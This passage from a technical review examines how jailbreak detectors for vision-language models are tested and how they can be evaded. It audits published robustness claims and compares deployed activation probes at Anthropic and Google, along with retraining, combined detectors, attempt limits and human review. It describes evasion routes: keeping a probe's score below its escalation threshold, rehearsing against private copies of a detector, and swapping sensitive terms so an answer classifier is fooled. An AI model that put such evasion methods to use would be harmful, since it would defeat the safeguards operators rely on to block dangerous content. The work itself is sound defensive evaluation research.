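This reasoning doesn't fully carry over to jailbreak detectors. A perfect detector would flag every input that draws a harmful answer, so even an ideal attack with no limits could never both draw a harmful answer and evade the detector. The tester can instead check the two goals separately, with no limits on the attack. The attack should draw a harmful answer when there is no detector, and it should score below the detector's threshold when no harmful answer is required, because an ordinary photograph with an ordinary question does so. If the attack passes both checks but can't achieve both goals at once, the detector may be robust or the attack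 may be bad at combining them.

### Planting a success for the attack to find

One way to distinguish these explanations is to modify the defence so that a successful input definitely exists, and then see whether the attack finds one. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, developed such a test for image classifiers:

1. Take an image and generate random variants of it, some only slightly altered and others altered as much as the threat model allows.
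2. Keep the classifier's inner layers but train a new final layer to separate the two groups perfectly.
3. Run the original attack on this new classifier, starting from the unaltered image. Any of the strongly altered variants would count as a success.
4. Run a random search with about the same number of tries to measure how hard the test is.

If the attack fails on the modified classifier, its failure on the original is not evidence of robustness. Zimmermann and colleagues applied this test to the developers' own evaluations of thirteen published defences, and eleven failed. Later attacks had already broken nine of those eleven defences, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two with stronger attacks.

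Detectors need two versions of the test. In the regular version, the planted successes are variants that the detector does not flag. An attack could pass this version while ignoring the detector, because the detector may flag few inputs in the modified task. The inverted version therefore reverses the detector's verdict, so the attack must find a variant that the detector would normally flag. An attack that properly accounts for the detector should pass both versions.

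Testers could adapt this idea to jailbreak detectors. For KCD, they could add 50 copies of a known successful jailbreak's activation to the benign reference set. The jailbreak's distance to its 50th-nearest benign example would then be zero, and a detector with a threshold of 0 would let it through. If the jailbreak lies within the threat model, the attack has at least one success to find. An attack that finds none is too weak to support a claim about the original detector. The attack should not start from the planted jailbreak, because the test would then be trivial.

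Passing all these checks doesn't prove that a detector is robust, because the checks detect only known kinds of failure. A tester can still argue that a much better attack is unlikely. Tramèr and colleagues made this argument about the defence with one detector per class, which they weakened but did not break completely. The defence was simple and showed no sign of gradient masking, their attacks were also simple, and using more steps and ten random starting points reduced accuracy by only one more percentage point.

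### Uncertainty

A joint success rate is uncertain partly because the number of tests is limited. For 20 successes in 100 independent attempts, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 13% to 29%. If the attempts cover only ten requests, the uncertainty is larger, because attempts at the same request tend to succeed or fail together.

Adaptive searches make this problem worse. Deep and colleagues report no leaks in 15,000 attacks on two defences that filtered the model's answers. If the attacks were independent, the 95% upper limit on the leak rate would be about 0.02%. But each round built on the one before, and the 15,000 attacks came from six separate runs. If we count runs instead of attacks and pool the two defences, the 95% upper limit on the chance that a new run would succeed is 39%. The repeated runs are still useful, because a single run would have put almost no limit on that chance.

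The second kind of uncertainty is about how strong the attack is, and confidence intervals do not cover it. Apart from sampling and judging errors, a measured joint success rate is a lower bound on what attackers can achieve. A stronger attack can raise the rate, and the weaker attack's results do not show by how much.

### Releasing the detector and inviting independent tests

Outside researchers can look for better attacks only if they can run the detector. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* reports that some of its authors spent five times as long rebuilding the ICLR 2018 defences as testing them. The paper recommends that developers release the code and the exact trained model behind the published results, with a single command that runs the whole defence on an input.

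For an activation-based detector, the release should include the trained classifier or projection, any stored reference vectors, the chosen layers, the threshold and the exact version of the vision-language model. Training code alone isn't enough, because a retrained copy could behave quite differently from the detector in the paper. MCD's false positive rate, for example, varied widely between training runs.

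Nasr and colleagues advise developers to spend time trying to break their own defences by hand, since developers are often best placed to know the weak points. But developers also have a reason to stop early, and independent testers, who don't, are scarce. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues estimated that one paper re-evaluated existing defences for every ten that proposed new ones.

Independent testers can make mistakes too, so they should show their results to the developers before publishing. Tramèr and colleagues contacted the developers of all thirteen defences they broke and offered to send the attack images. Twelve teams replied, and all confirmed the results. Testers who don't want to publish working jailbreaks could share them privately with the developers and publish only the test design and success rates.

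### A reporting checklist

Carlini and colleagues warn against following their own checklist mechanically, since a useless defence could satisfy every item. With that caution, a report on an adaptive evaluation of a jailbreak detector should include:

- the threat model, with any result that depends on secrecy reported separately
- the threshold, how the developer set it, and the false positive rate on each benign source
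- the number of attempts in each of the four cells: flagged or not, and harmful answer or not
- joint success per attempt and per request, at more than one false positive rate
- success for each kind of attacker, and for all of them combined request by request
- the budget for each attacker, including queries, steps, restarts, computing time and hours of human work
- curves showing how joint success changes with the number of queries and the size of the image changes
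- the criteria for a harmful answer, the judge's error rate and the number of answers that people checked
- confidence intervals that account for repeated attempts at the same request, and results from separate runs
- success without the detector, and the results of the other checks on the attack
- the code, trained detector, reference data and model version
- who carried out the attacks, what they knew and whether they were independent of the developers

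## Auditing the robustness claims of published detectors

Gan and colleagues attacked their own detector, JDJN, and report in an appendix that it still detected 90.3% of attacks by someone who knew how it worked. They conclude that it has "significant robustness". The figure describes only one kind of attack, and several details of that attack suggest that a better one could evade JDJN more often.

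### How the test worked

The attack changes only the image. It starts from an original image *i*₀ and adjusts the pixels in small steps, using gradients to reduce

*L* = CE(*i*, *t*) + *α* ‖*z*(*i*₀) − *z*(*i*)‖.

The cross-entropy CE(*i*, *t*) falls as the model becomes more likely to give *t*, the harmful answer the attacker wants. The vector *z* contains the features that JDJN uses, so the second term grows as the altered image's features move away from the original's. The weight *α* sets how much this evasion term counts.

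The test had several strengths. The attacker knew how the defence worked and pursued both goals at once, and Gan and colleagues tried a range of settings instead of reusing an old attack unchanged. A gradient attack is also a suitable test of JDJN, because JDJN's classifier computes a weighted sum of activations, with no random choices or neighbour searches to disrupt the gradient. Gradient masking is therefore an unlikely reason for the attack's limited success.

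### What the evasion term measures

To evade JDJN, an attacker needs the classifier's score to fall on the benign side of its boundary. The evasion term instead measures how far the features have moved in any direction. Suppose a detector reads two features and flags an input when the first one exceeds 3. The original image is at (0, 0), and the attack considers two altered versions:

| Features | Distance from the original | Detector's verdict |
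|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | 4 | Flags |
| (0, 10) | 10 | Lets through |

The evasion term gives a better score to the first image, which the detector flags, than to the second, which it misses. On LLaVA, JDJN uses up to several hundred neurons, but its decision depends only on one weighted sum of them. The attack therefore restricts how the activations can change in hundreds of directions when only one affects the decision.

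Staying close to the original image could still be a reasonable strategy, because an altered image with exactly the same features as an unflagged original would escape any detector that reads only those features. But the features depend on both the text and the image, and Gan and colleagues don't say what text accompanied the original. If that text was the harmful request, JDJN may have flagged the original too, and staying close to it would have kept the attack on the side of the boundary that JDJN flags.

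### Choosing the attack by its loss

Gan and colleagues tried several step sizes and values of *α*, and chose the combination that reduced the loss most. They call the resulting attack "the strongest adaptive attack we could formulate", but a lower loss doesn't necessarily mean that the attack evades the detector more often.

If "loss" here means the total *L*, this rule favours attacks that ignore the detector. The evasion term is zero at the original image, so every value of *α* gives the same starting loss. Elsewhere, the term can only add to the loss, and a larger *α* adds more. A perfect search would therefore achieve its greatest reduction with the smallest *α*. Setting *α* to zero, which gives an ordinary attack with no evasion term, would do at least as well as any other value.

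Suppose the starting loss is 5 and the search can reach two images, both of which draw a harmful answer:

| Image | Cross-entropy | Feature distance | Total loss, *α* = 0.1 | Total loss, *α* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 4 | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| B | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.55 | 2.0 |

With *α* = 0.1, the search picks image A and reduces the loss by 4.1. With *α* = 1, it picks image B and reduces the loss by 3.0. The selection rule therefore chooses *α* = 0.1. If the detector flags A but not B, the tester has discarded the setting that evaded detection.

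A real search isn't perfect, so we can't tell from this argument how much the rule affected JDJN's result. The best step size was also the smallest one tested, and an even smaller one might have done better. Choosing the settings by joint success, on requests kept separate from the final test, would have avoided the problem with *α*.

### What the 90.3% leaves out

Gan and colleagues report a detection rate but no joint success rate, so it isn't clear how many undetected inputs drew a harmful answer. They also omit other details needed to interpret the result.

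The paper covers four models, but the appendix doesn't specify which one the adaptive attack targeted. The attack escaped detection 9.7% of the time. The closest comparison is JAMLLM, which also optimises an image by gradient but doesn't take the detector into account.

| Model | Ordinary JAMLLM attacks that JDJN missed |
|---|---|
| LLaVA | 5.8% |
| Janus-pro | 14.7% |
| Qwen-VL | 0% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 5.5% |

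On LLaVA, Qwen-VL and MiniGPT-4, adapting the attack would have raised the miss rate by about 4 to 10 percentage points. On Janus-pro, the adaptive attack would have evaded detection less often than the ordinary one. That would be a sign that the adaptive attack was weak, because an attacker who knows about the detector can always use the ordinary attack instead.

A rate of 90.3% would be more impressive if the attack could change pixels without limit than if it could make only tiny changes.

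The precision of a reported detection rate depends on the number of attacks tested. A rate of 90.3% could come from 28 detections in 31 attacks, with a 95% confidence interval of about 75% to 97%, or from 280 in 310, with an interval of about 87% to 93%.

**The false positive rate.** Gan and colleagues don't state whether they kept the 5% cap from their main experiments.

The attacker never tries rewording the request, changing the layout of the image or searching without gradients, so JDJN's resistance to these methods has not been measured, even though rewording the request would also change the features JDJN reads.

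Some of this information may be in the paper's public reviews or its supplementary code, which Gan and colleagues say reproduces all their results. An outsider could also use the code to repeat the test with a better objective.

Gan and colleagues argue that JDJN succeeds because the changes needed to draw a harmful answer "inevitably" shift the features enough to be detected. That claim is wrong if any of the 9.7% that escaped detection were successful jailbreaks. If none were, the joint success rate, which counts only attacks that both escape detection and draw a harmful answer, was zero, and reporting it would have made a much stronger case for the detector.

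### What 90.3% would mean over ten attempts

Suppose every undetected attack draws a harmful answer and repeated attempts are independent. The chance that ten attempts all fail would be 0.903¹⁰ ≈ 0.36, so the attacker would succeed at least once about 64% of the time. Seven attempts would be enough for a better-than-even chance of success.

The result depends heavily on how many of the undetected attacks were jailbreaks. The first column below gives that share, and the others give the chance of at least one success:

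| Undetected attacks that draw a harmful answer | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 30 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 9.7% | 64% | 95% |
| Half | 4.9% | 39% | 77% |
| One in ten | 1.0% | 9% | 25% |

There are good reasons to doubt that all of the attacks succeeded. If an attack keeps the features close to the original's, the model may still refuse. Many of the jailbreaks that JDJN misses also produce only vague answers, which may be useless to an attacker.

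If Gan and colleagues tested only successful attacks, as in their main experiments, every undetected attack was a jailbreak by their definition, and the 9.7% is the share of successful jailbreaks that the detector missed. If the attack drew a harmful answer half the time, about 4.9% of all attempts would both draw a harmful answer and evade the detector, as in the second row.

The 64% figure assumes that attempts are independent, so the true rate could be lower or higher. Resubmitting the same image and text produces the same features and the same verdict, so an attacker gains nothing from exact repetition. JDJN may also miss attempts on some requests more often than on others, which would lower the figure. If it missed 19.4% of attempts on half the requests and none on the rest, the average would still be 9.7%, but ten attempts would succeed on only about 44% of requests. An attacker who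 learns from each failure, however, could do better than 64%.

The ordinary attack on Janus-pro gives a similar estimate without the first assumption. JAMLLM drew a harmful answer in 96.4% of attempts, and JDJN missed 14.7% of those successes, so about 14.2% of attempts both drew a harmful answer and escaped detection. At that rate, an attacker making ten independent attempts would succeed at least once about 78% of the time, even without knowing about JDJN.

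Ten attempts against a detector with a 90.3% detection rate would also trigger about nine alarms on average. An attacker could avoid these alarms by practising on a private copy of the model and detector. Fine-tuning the model privately might not prevent this, because JDJN seems to select mostly the same neurons after fine-tuning. When Gan and colleagues fine-tuned a version of LLaVA to work with screenshots, 80% to 94% of the neurons selected at each layer had also been selected in the original model. An attacker with only the public model could therefore identify many of the same neurons, although an attack that evades a copy of the detector may still fail against the real one.

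### Other uses of "robust" and "adaptive"

Papers on the other detectors also use words that suggest resistance to a determined attacker, but the words often refer to something else. In their abstract, Jiang and colleagues present HiddenDetect as a way to strengthen "robustness against multimodal threats", which they measure with existing collections of attacks in the experiments described earlier. "Adaptive memory", in the title of the JailDAM paper by Nian and colleagues, refers to a memory bank that the detector updates during use. The "unknown" attacks in the title of the LoD paper are attacks absent from the detector's training data.

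*Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* uses "robust" in several ways. The "robust" test of JailDAM adds unfamiliar benign inputs. The paper also calls its RCS detectors robust because results change little with the number of neighbours, and its layer selection robust because different datasets lead to similar layers. These properties are useful, but none of them involves an attacker who knows about the detector.

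The table separates these claims from adaptive testing.

| Detector | Adaptive test by its developers | Independent adaptive test | Access assumed | Metric | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | – | – | – |
| JailDAM | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | – | – | – |
| LoD | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | – | – | – |
| RCS (MCD and KCD) | None in the main experiments or ablations | Not confirmed | – | – | – |
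| JDJN | Yes | Not confirmed | Full knowledge of the defence | Detection rate | 90.3% |

"Not confirmed" means the question is open, because a test may exist in an appendix or a later paper. Even JDJN's row has no joint success rate, the number that would matter most to an operator.

In their discussion of ethics, the RCS developers write that attackers could study the method and design ways around it, but they judge that the benefits of publishing outweigh this risk.

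The RCS detectors failed on multi-turn conversations that nobody had designed to evade them, so an attacker might use such conversations to get around RCS without knowing anything about the detector.

The RCS paper describes the detectors' quick improvement after retraining as adaptability. In that experiment, however, only the defender adapted. An adaptive test would let the attacker respond to the retrained detector.

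### What fixed attacks already establish

An attacker who knows about a detector can do at least as well as one who doesn't. A high joint success rate for a fixed attack is therefore enough to show that a detector is weak, even without an adaptive test.

Gan and colleagues tested HiddenDetect and JailDAM on successful JAMLLM attacks, with false positives capped at 5%. They also tested First-to-know, a linear classifier that reads the model's scores for the first word of its answer. The table gives each detector's miss rate and the attack's joint success rate:

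| Detector | Missed on LLaVA | Joint success on LLaVA | Missed on Janus-pro | Joint success on Janus-pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | 66.0% | 60% | 38.9% | 38% |
| JailDAM | 65.8% | 59% | 56.7% | 55% |
| First-to-know | 56.7% | 51% | 67.7% | 65% |
| JDJN | 5.8% | 5% | 14.7% | 14% |

On these models, HiddenDetect and JailDAM let through about 38% to 60% of all attempts with JAMLLM, an attack that was not designed to evade them. An adaptive attacker with the same access to the model could also use JAMLLM, so these rates are minimums for that attacker at this threshold. JailDAM's result is unsurprising because Nian and colleagues left faint pixel perturbations to other defences.

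The same detectors can look strong against other attacks. On LLaVA, JailDAM caught 91.3% of JailbreakV-28K attacks and 92.6% of FigStep attacks, while First-to-know caught 100% and 95.2%. A developer who tested only on those collections would have missed the weakness.

These figures come from a paper proposing a rival detector, so there was less reason to tune HiddenDetect and JailDAM carefully. The rival detector was also trained on attack examples, which neither HiddenDetect nor JailDAM uses in the same way. Better tuning might narrow the gap, but it would have to eliminate most of the misses to change the conclusion for pixel attacks.

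### What rests on inference

Fixed attacks give much lower minimums for LoD, RCS and JDJN, which caught most attacks in the static tests. Apart from RCS's failure on multi-turn conversations, the main evidence that an adaptive attacker could defeat these detectors is what happened to similar defences. None of the independent re-evaluations described earlier included any of the five detectors.

Some of those defences closely resemble the published detectors. KCD is similar to the density detector that Carlini and Wagner evaded. MCD uses the same distance measure as the detector from Lee and colleagues, whose claimed robustness Tramèr found implausible. JDJN and LoD apply trained classifiers to activations. Carlini and Wagner evaded another detector that did this, using changes too small to see.

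The comparison is imperfect because the earlier attackers only needed an image classifier to choose a wrong label, while a jailbreak has to make a model produce a useful harmful answer. That narrower goal could make evasion harder. But the earlier attackers also had to keep their changes small, while someone using a public chat service can upload any image and rewrite the prompt.

LoD, RCS and JDJN would therefore probably do much worse against a capable adaptive attacker than in their static tests. But the earlier results can't show how much worse, or how much work the attacker would need to put in.

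## Using a detector that can be evaded

A detector that determined attackers can evade may still be worth running. It can block attacks that people copy from one another, make new attacks harder to develop, and alert the operator to users who keep trying. The evidence is strongest for blocking copied attacks and weakest for alerting the operator. Activation-based detectors also add little computation, so even a modest benefit could justify using one, provided it rarely flags harmless inputs.

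### Running costs

*Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* reports that KCD adds 4.0% to the time of a forward pass through LLaVA, and MCD adds 5.5%. Most of the added time comes from the projection network. KCD's neighbour search takes 0.6% of a pass, and MCD's distance calculation takes 1.2%. Writing a full answer requires many passes, so the detectors' share of the total time is smaller.

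JDJN took 1.02 seconds per input on LLaVA, compared with 84.27 for JailGuard. The gap was proportionally larger on Janus-pro, where Gan and colleagues measured 0.26 seconds for JDJN and 31.25 for JailGuard. JDJN's times presumably include the model's own forward pass, so they aren't comparable with the percentages for KCD and MCD.

Linear probes, which are linear classifiers that read activations, still need little computation on larger models. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that a probe reading every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, some 21,000 times as many.

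### Anthropic's classifier for Claude

Cunningham and colleagues work at Anthropic, which uses such a probe to guard its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes an earlier system with one classifier for prompts and another for answers. That system added 23% to computing costs and refused 0.38% of production traffic.

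The new system works in two stages:

1. While Claude writes its answer, the probe reads the activations and updates its score at each token.
2. If the score passes a threshold, a larger classifier, fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, reads the prompt and answer together. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's.

Training such a probe is awkward because it scores each token, but the labels apply to whole exchanges. A harmful exchange often begins harmlessly, and ordinary training would penalise the probe for giving that opening a low score. Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the score over 16 tokens and weight each position's error in proportion to exp(*z*), where *z* is the averaged score. If *z* is −3, −3 and 4 at three points in a harmful exchange, the weights are about 0.1%, 0.1% and 99.8%, so the harmless opening has almost no effect on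 training. In a harmless exchange, the same rule puts nearly all the weight on the highest-scoring false alarm.

From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, Anthropic ran the system on production traffic in a shadow deployment, which normally means the system's verdicts don't affect users. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the complete system flagged 0.05%. Cunningham and colleagues don't report how many flagged queries were harmless, so the exact false positive rate is unknown. But nearly all traffic is presumably benign, so the rate would be about 0.05% even if every flag were wrong. The rate is probably higher for some users, because the probe alone flagged more benign scientific requests than the separate classifiers did.

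Anthropic also offered bounties of up to $35,000 for jailbreaks that worked on eight target questions. An attack counted as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it got the model to answer more than five of them, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. The table compares the system with three predecessors. The first row shows a later implementation of the 2025 design.

| System | Relative computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team queries | Production traffic refused |
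|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading both together | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving in computation is much better established than the gain in robustness. At the first system's rate, 198,000 queries would have turned up 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of turning up one or none. Anthropic also changed the bounties and half of the target questions between campaigns.

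No participant found a jailbreak that made either of the last two systems answer all eight questions at that level of detail. However, expert testers outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the third system, using automated tools and substantial effort. The bounty results are therefore weak evidence of what the most capable attackers could do. Participants could only query the defended model, so the campaign did not test attackers with access to its weights. Cunningham and colleagues report no tests with images.

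### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Google has also deployed probes in its Gemini models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind them, which covers requests for help with cyberattacks. The paper's probes read activations from one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash and classify only the input.

Production inputs can be far longer than those in academic tests. A linear probe that averaged its scores over all tokens missed 99.1% of attacks placed in very long prompts. In a prompt of a million tokens, a harmful passage of 100 tokens makes up only 0.01% of the tokens averaged. Kramár and colleagues selected a probe that takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest one. It missed 3.0% of these attacks, although it was trained only on short prompts and conversations.

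This table compares the selected probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, prompted to act as a classifier. The table's figures are research results, not error rates from the deployed probes.

| Test inputs | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| **Benign inputs flagged** | | |
| Short coding prompts | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Long coding prompts | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Short questions about security | 6.7% | 14.1% |
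| Conversations about security | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| **Attacks missed** | | |
| Short harmful requests | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Requests placed in long prompts | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Known jailbreaks | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Multi-turn attacks | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Adaptive red-teaming | 42.5% | 20.7% |

For the adaptive test, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each harmful request as part of a story, and another model checked that the answer was still harmful. The test used the same kind of rewritten prompts for every classifier, so an attacker who tailored prompts to the selected probe could probably do better. Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. They describe all their test inputs as prompts or conversations and do not mention images.

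### Copied attacks and new attacks

The Gemini results support using probes against copied attacks. When the researchers applied publicly known jailbreak methods to short harmful requests, the probe's miss rate fell from 8.6% to 2.4%, so the methods made the requests easier to detect. For images, JDJN's static results are similarly encouraging, but those of HiddenDetect and JailDAM show that some detectors let many existing attacks through. How much harm a detector prevents this way also depends on how many attackers only copy. These tests don't measure that, though operators may assume that most do.

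Some evidence suggests that detection makes new attacks take more work to find. Participants found four jailbreaks that got all eight questions answered despite Anthropic's separate prompt and answer classifiers, spending an average of 27 hours on each. They found only one against the single classifier that read the prompt and answer together, and it took 100 hours. These times are self-reported and cover only five jailbreaks, and neither system used activations. The one high-risk vulnerability found in the system with the probe took 30 hours to find.

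Evading a detector can also make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, using two attacks that had evaded the older classifiers. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one attack and 32.3% with the other. This difference suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce accuracy less. Gan and colleagues did not measure the attacker's time or the quality of the answers in their adaptive test of JDJN, so there is no similar estimate for that detector.

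Only the first attacker has to work out how to evade the detector. Once someone publishes a working method, others can copy it until the operator updates the detector.

### Retraining on new attacks

The RCS detectors missed multi-turn attacks until a few examples were added to their training data. The detectors were trained with 0 to 50 conversations from the SafeMTData dataset and tested on 100 others, with five runs at each setting. With five to ten examples, KCD on LLaVA caught nearly all the attacks.

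This shows that the developers could repair the detector, but not that the repaired detector would resist an attacker who responds. The training and test conversations came from the same dataset, so the detector only had to recognise more attacks of a kind it had just seen. A real attacker would try something else once the old conversations stopped working. To test resistance, the developers would have to keep the retrained detector unchanged while attackers search for a new method, retrain it on what they find, and repeat. If each search took longer than the last, retraining would be making the detector more robust rather than only removing one attack at a time.

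The experiment also does not show how many harmless conversations the repaired detector would flag. The benign test inputs in the main RCS benchmark are single prompts or questions, so a detector that had learned to flag any long conversation could still do well on them. Kramár and colleagues trained and tested on both attack conversations and harmless ones, and their results were much weaker. The probe they selected missed 26.3% of multi-turn attacks and flagged 11.5% of harmless conversations about security.

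Repairing a detector quickly still reduces the time that attackers have a working method. Suppose attackers need seven days to find a new method after each update, and the operator needs two days to discover it and retrain. A working method then exists for two days out of every nine, or 22% of the time. If discovery and retraining take 21 days, the share rises to 75%. Retraining on ten examples may take minutes, so most of the delay will probably come from discovering the attack. The detector raises no alarm for an attack it misses, so the operator needs another way to find it.

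### Combining detectors

Suppose an operator runs two detectors, each of which misses 10% of attacks, and blocks anything that either one flags. It is tempting to multiply the miss rates and conclude that only 1% of attacks will get through. That is correct only if the detectors' errors are independent. In general, the share that both miss is

*m*₁*m*₂ + *ρ* √[*m*₁(1 − *m*₁) *m*₂(1 − *m*₂)],

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the miss rates and *ρ* is the correlation between the misses. For 1,000 attacks, this gives:

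| Relationship between the misses | Attacks that both detectors miss |
|---|---|
| Independent (*ρ* = 0) | 10 |
| Moderately correlated (*ρ* = 0.3) | 37 |
| Identical (*ρ* = 1) | 100 |

Two detectors that read the same activations, or that learned from the same attacks, are likely to miss some of the same attacks. Cunningham and colleagues compared the scores that different classifiers gave to about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming. The activation probe's scores correlated less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other, although all had trained on similar data. Averaging the probe's scores with the separate classifier's also gave the lowest attack success rate of any pair. Adding an activation-based detector to a classifier that reads text can therefore improve detection.

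However, those exchanges were a fixed set, and an adaptive attacker searches for an attack that both detectors miss. That attacker could succeed more than 1% of the time, even if the detectors' misses are independent on known attacks.

The rule for combining the verdicts matters too. Take two independent detectors that each catch 90% of attacks and flag 1% of benign inputs:

| Rule | Attacks blocked | Benign inputs blocked |
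|---|---|---|
| Block if either flags | 99% | 1.99% |
| Block only if both flag | 81% | 0.01% |

Anthropic's two-stage system is closer to the "both" rule, because the larger classifier checks only what the probe escalates. The designers compensate by setting a low threshold for the probe. The probe escalates 5.5% of traffic, and the final score clears about 99% of that. This design keeps computation and false alarms low, but an attacker who keeps the probe's score below its threshold avoids the larger classifier entirely.

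Kramár and colleagues instead used the probe to classify the clear cases and a language model to classify the uncertain ones. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the language model, one version had a lower error than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost, although the uncertainty in these comparisons was large.

### Checking the model's answer

A check on the model's answer can catch attacks that a detector on the input misses. Such a check may be especially useful for vision-language models, because an attacker can adjust pixels to change the activations directly but can influence a text-only check only through the answer the model writes.

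In the April 2026 study by Deep and colleagues, an output filter protected three secrets in a model's instructions by blocking any answer that contained text from them. Nothing leaked in 15,000 attacks, whether the filter ran alone or with the other defences. When the researchers removed the filter from the combined defence, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, though none revealed a complete secret.

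The study has weaknesses besides the filter and the scoring program both relying on exact matching. The paper describes six runs of 5,000 attacks, which would make 30,000, so the total is unclear. Most of the researchers also work for Swept AI, which sells security testing for AI systems.

Even a perfect result would not carry over to jailbreak detection. The operator knows the secrets in advance, so the filter only has to search for a short list of strings. This doesn't require interpreting the answer, so no argument can affect whether a string matches. Harmful content can't be listed this way, because the same dangerous instructions can be worded in countless ways, and a sentence may be harmless in answer to one question and harmful in answer to another.

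Anthropic had this problem with its older answer classifier. Attackers had the model replace sensitive terms with innocent ones, so the answer looked harmless to a classifier that couldn't see the prompt. The later systems therefore read the prompt and answer together.

### Limits on attempts and human review

An operator can also limit how many attempts a user gets. Kramár and colleagues let an attacking model make up to ten attempts at each request and learn from its failures. Learning from failures did no better than starting from scratch each time, so most of the benefit came from having more attempts. Their best attack prompt succeeded 26% of the time in a single attempt. If that chance were the same for every request, at least one of five independent attempts would succeed 78% of the time. A limit of one or two attempts would prevent many of these successes.

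Anthropic's red-teaming suggests that limits could slow the search for new methods too. Participants averaged about 114 queries an hour, so the one who spent 30 hours finding the high-risk vulnerability might have made about 3,400 queries. A service that suspended users after repeated alarms would probably have interrupted that search. But Cunningham and colleagues don't report testing such suspensions, and an attacker could spread the queries over many accounts. Limits also don't stop someone from practising on a private copy of an open model.

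Human reviewers can correct false alarms, recognise users who keep trying, and label new attacks for retraining. Whether they have time to do so depends mainly on the flag rate. Consider a service with 10 million requests a day and reviewers who can each check 200:

| Share of requests flagged | Alarms per day | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05%, as in Anthropic's deployment | 5,000 | 25 |
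| 15.2%, MCD's false positive rate on LLaVA | 1,520,000 | 7,600 |

With MCD's published threshold, review would be impossible at this scale.

Reviewers who see only flagged requests also can't find the attacks that the detector misses. Random checks help little when those attacks are rare. If one unflagged request in 100,000 is a successful attack, checking 1,000 at random has about a 1% chance of finding one. Reviewers will probably find more by checking requests that score just below the threshold, or those on which the activation-based detector and the output check disagree.
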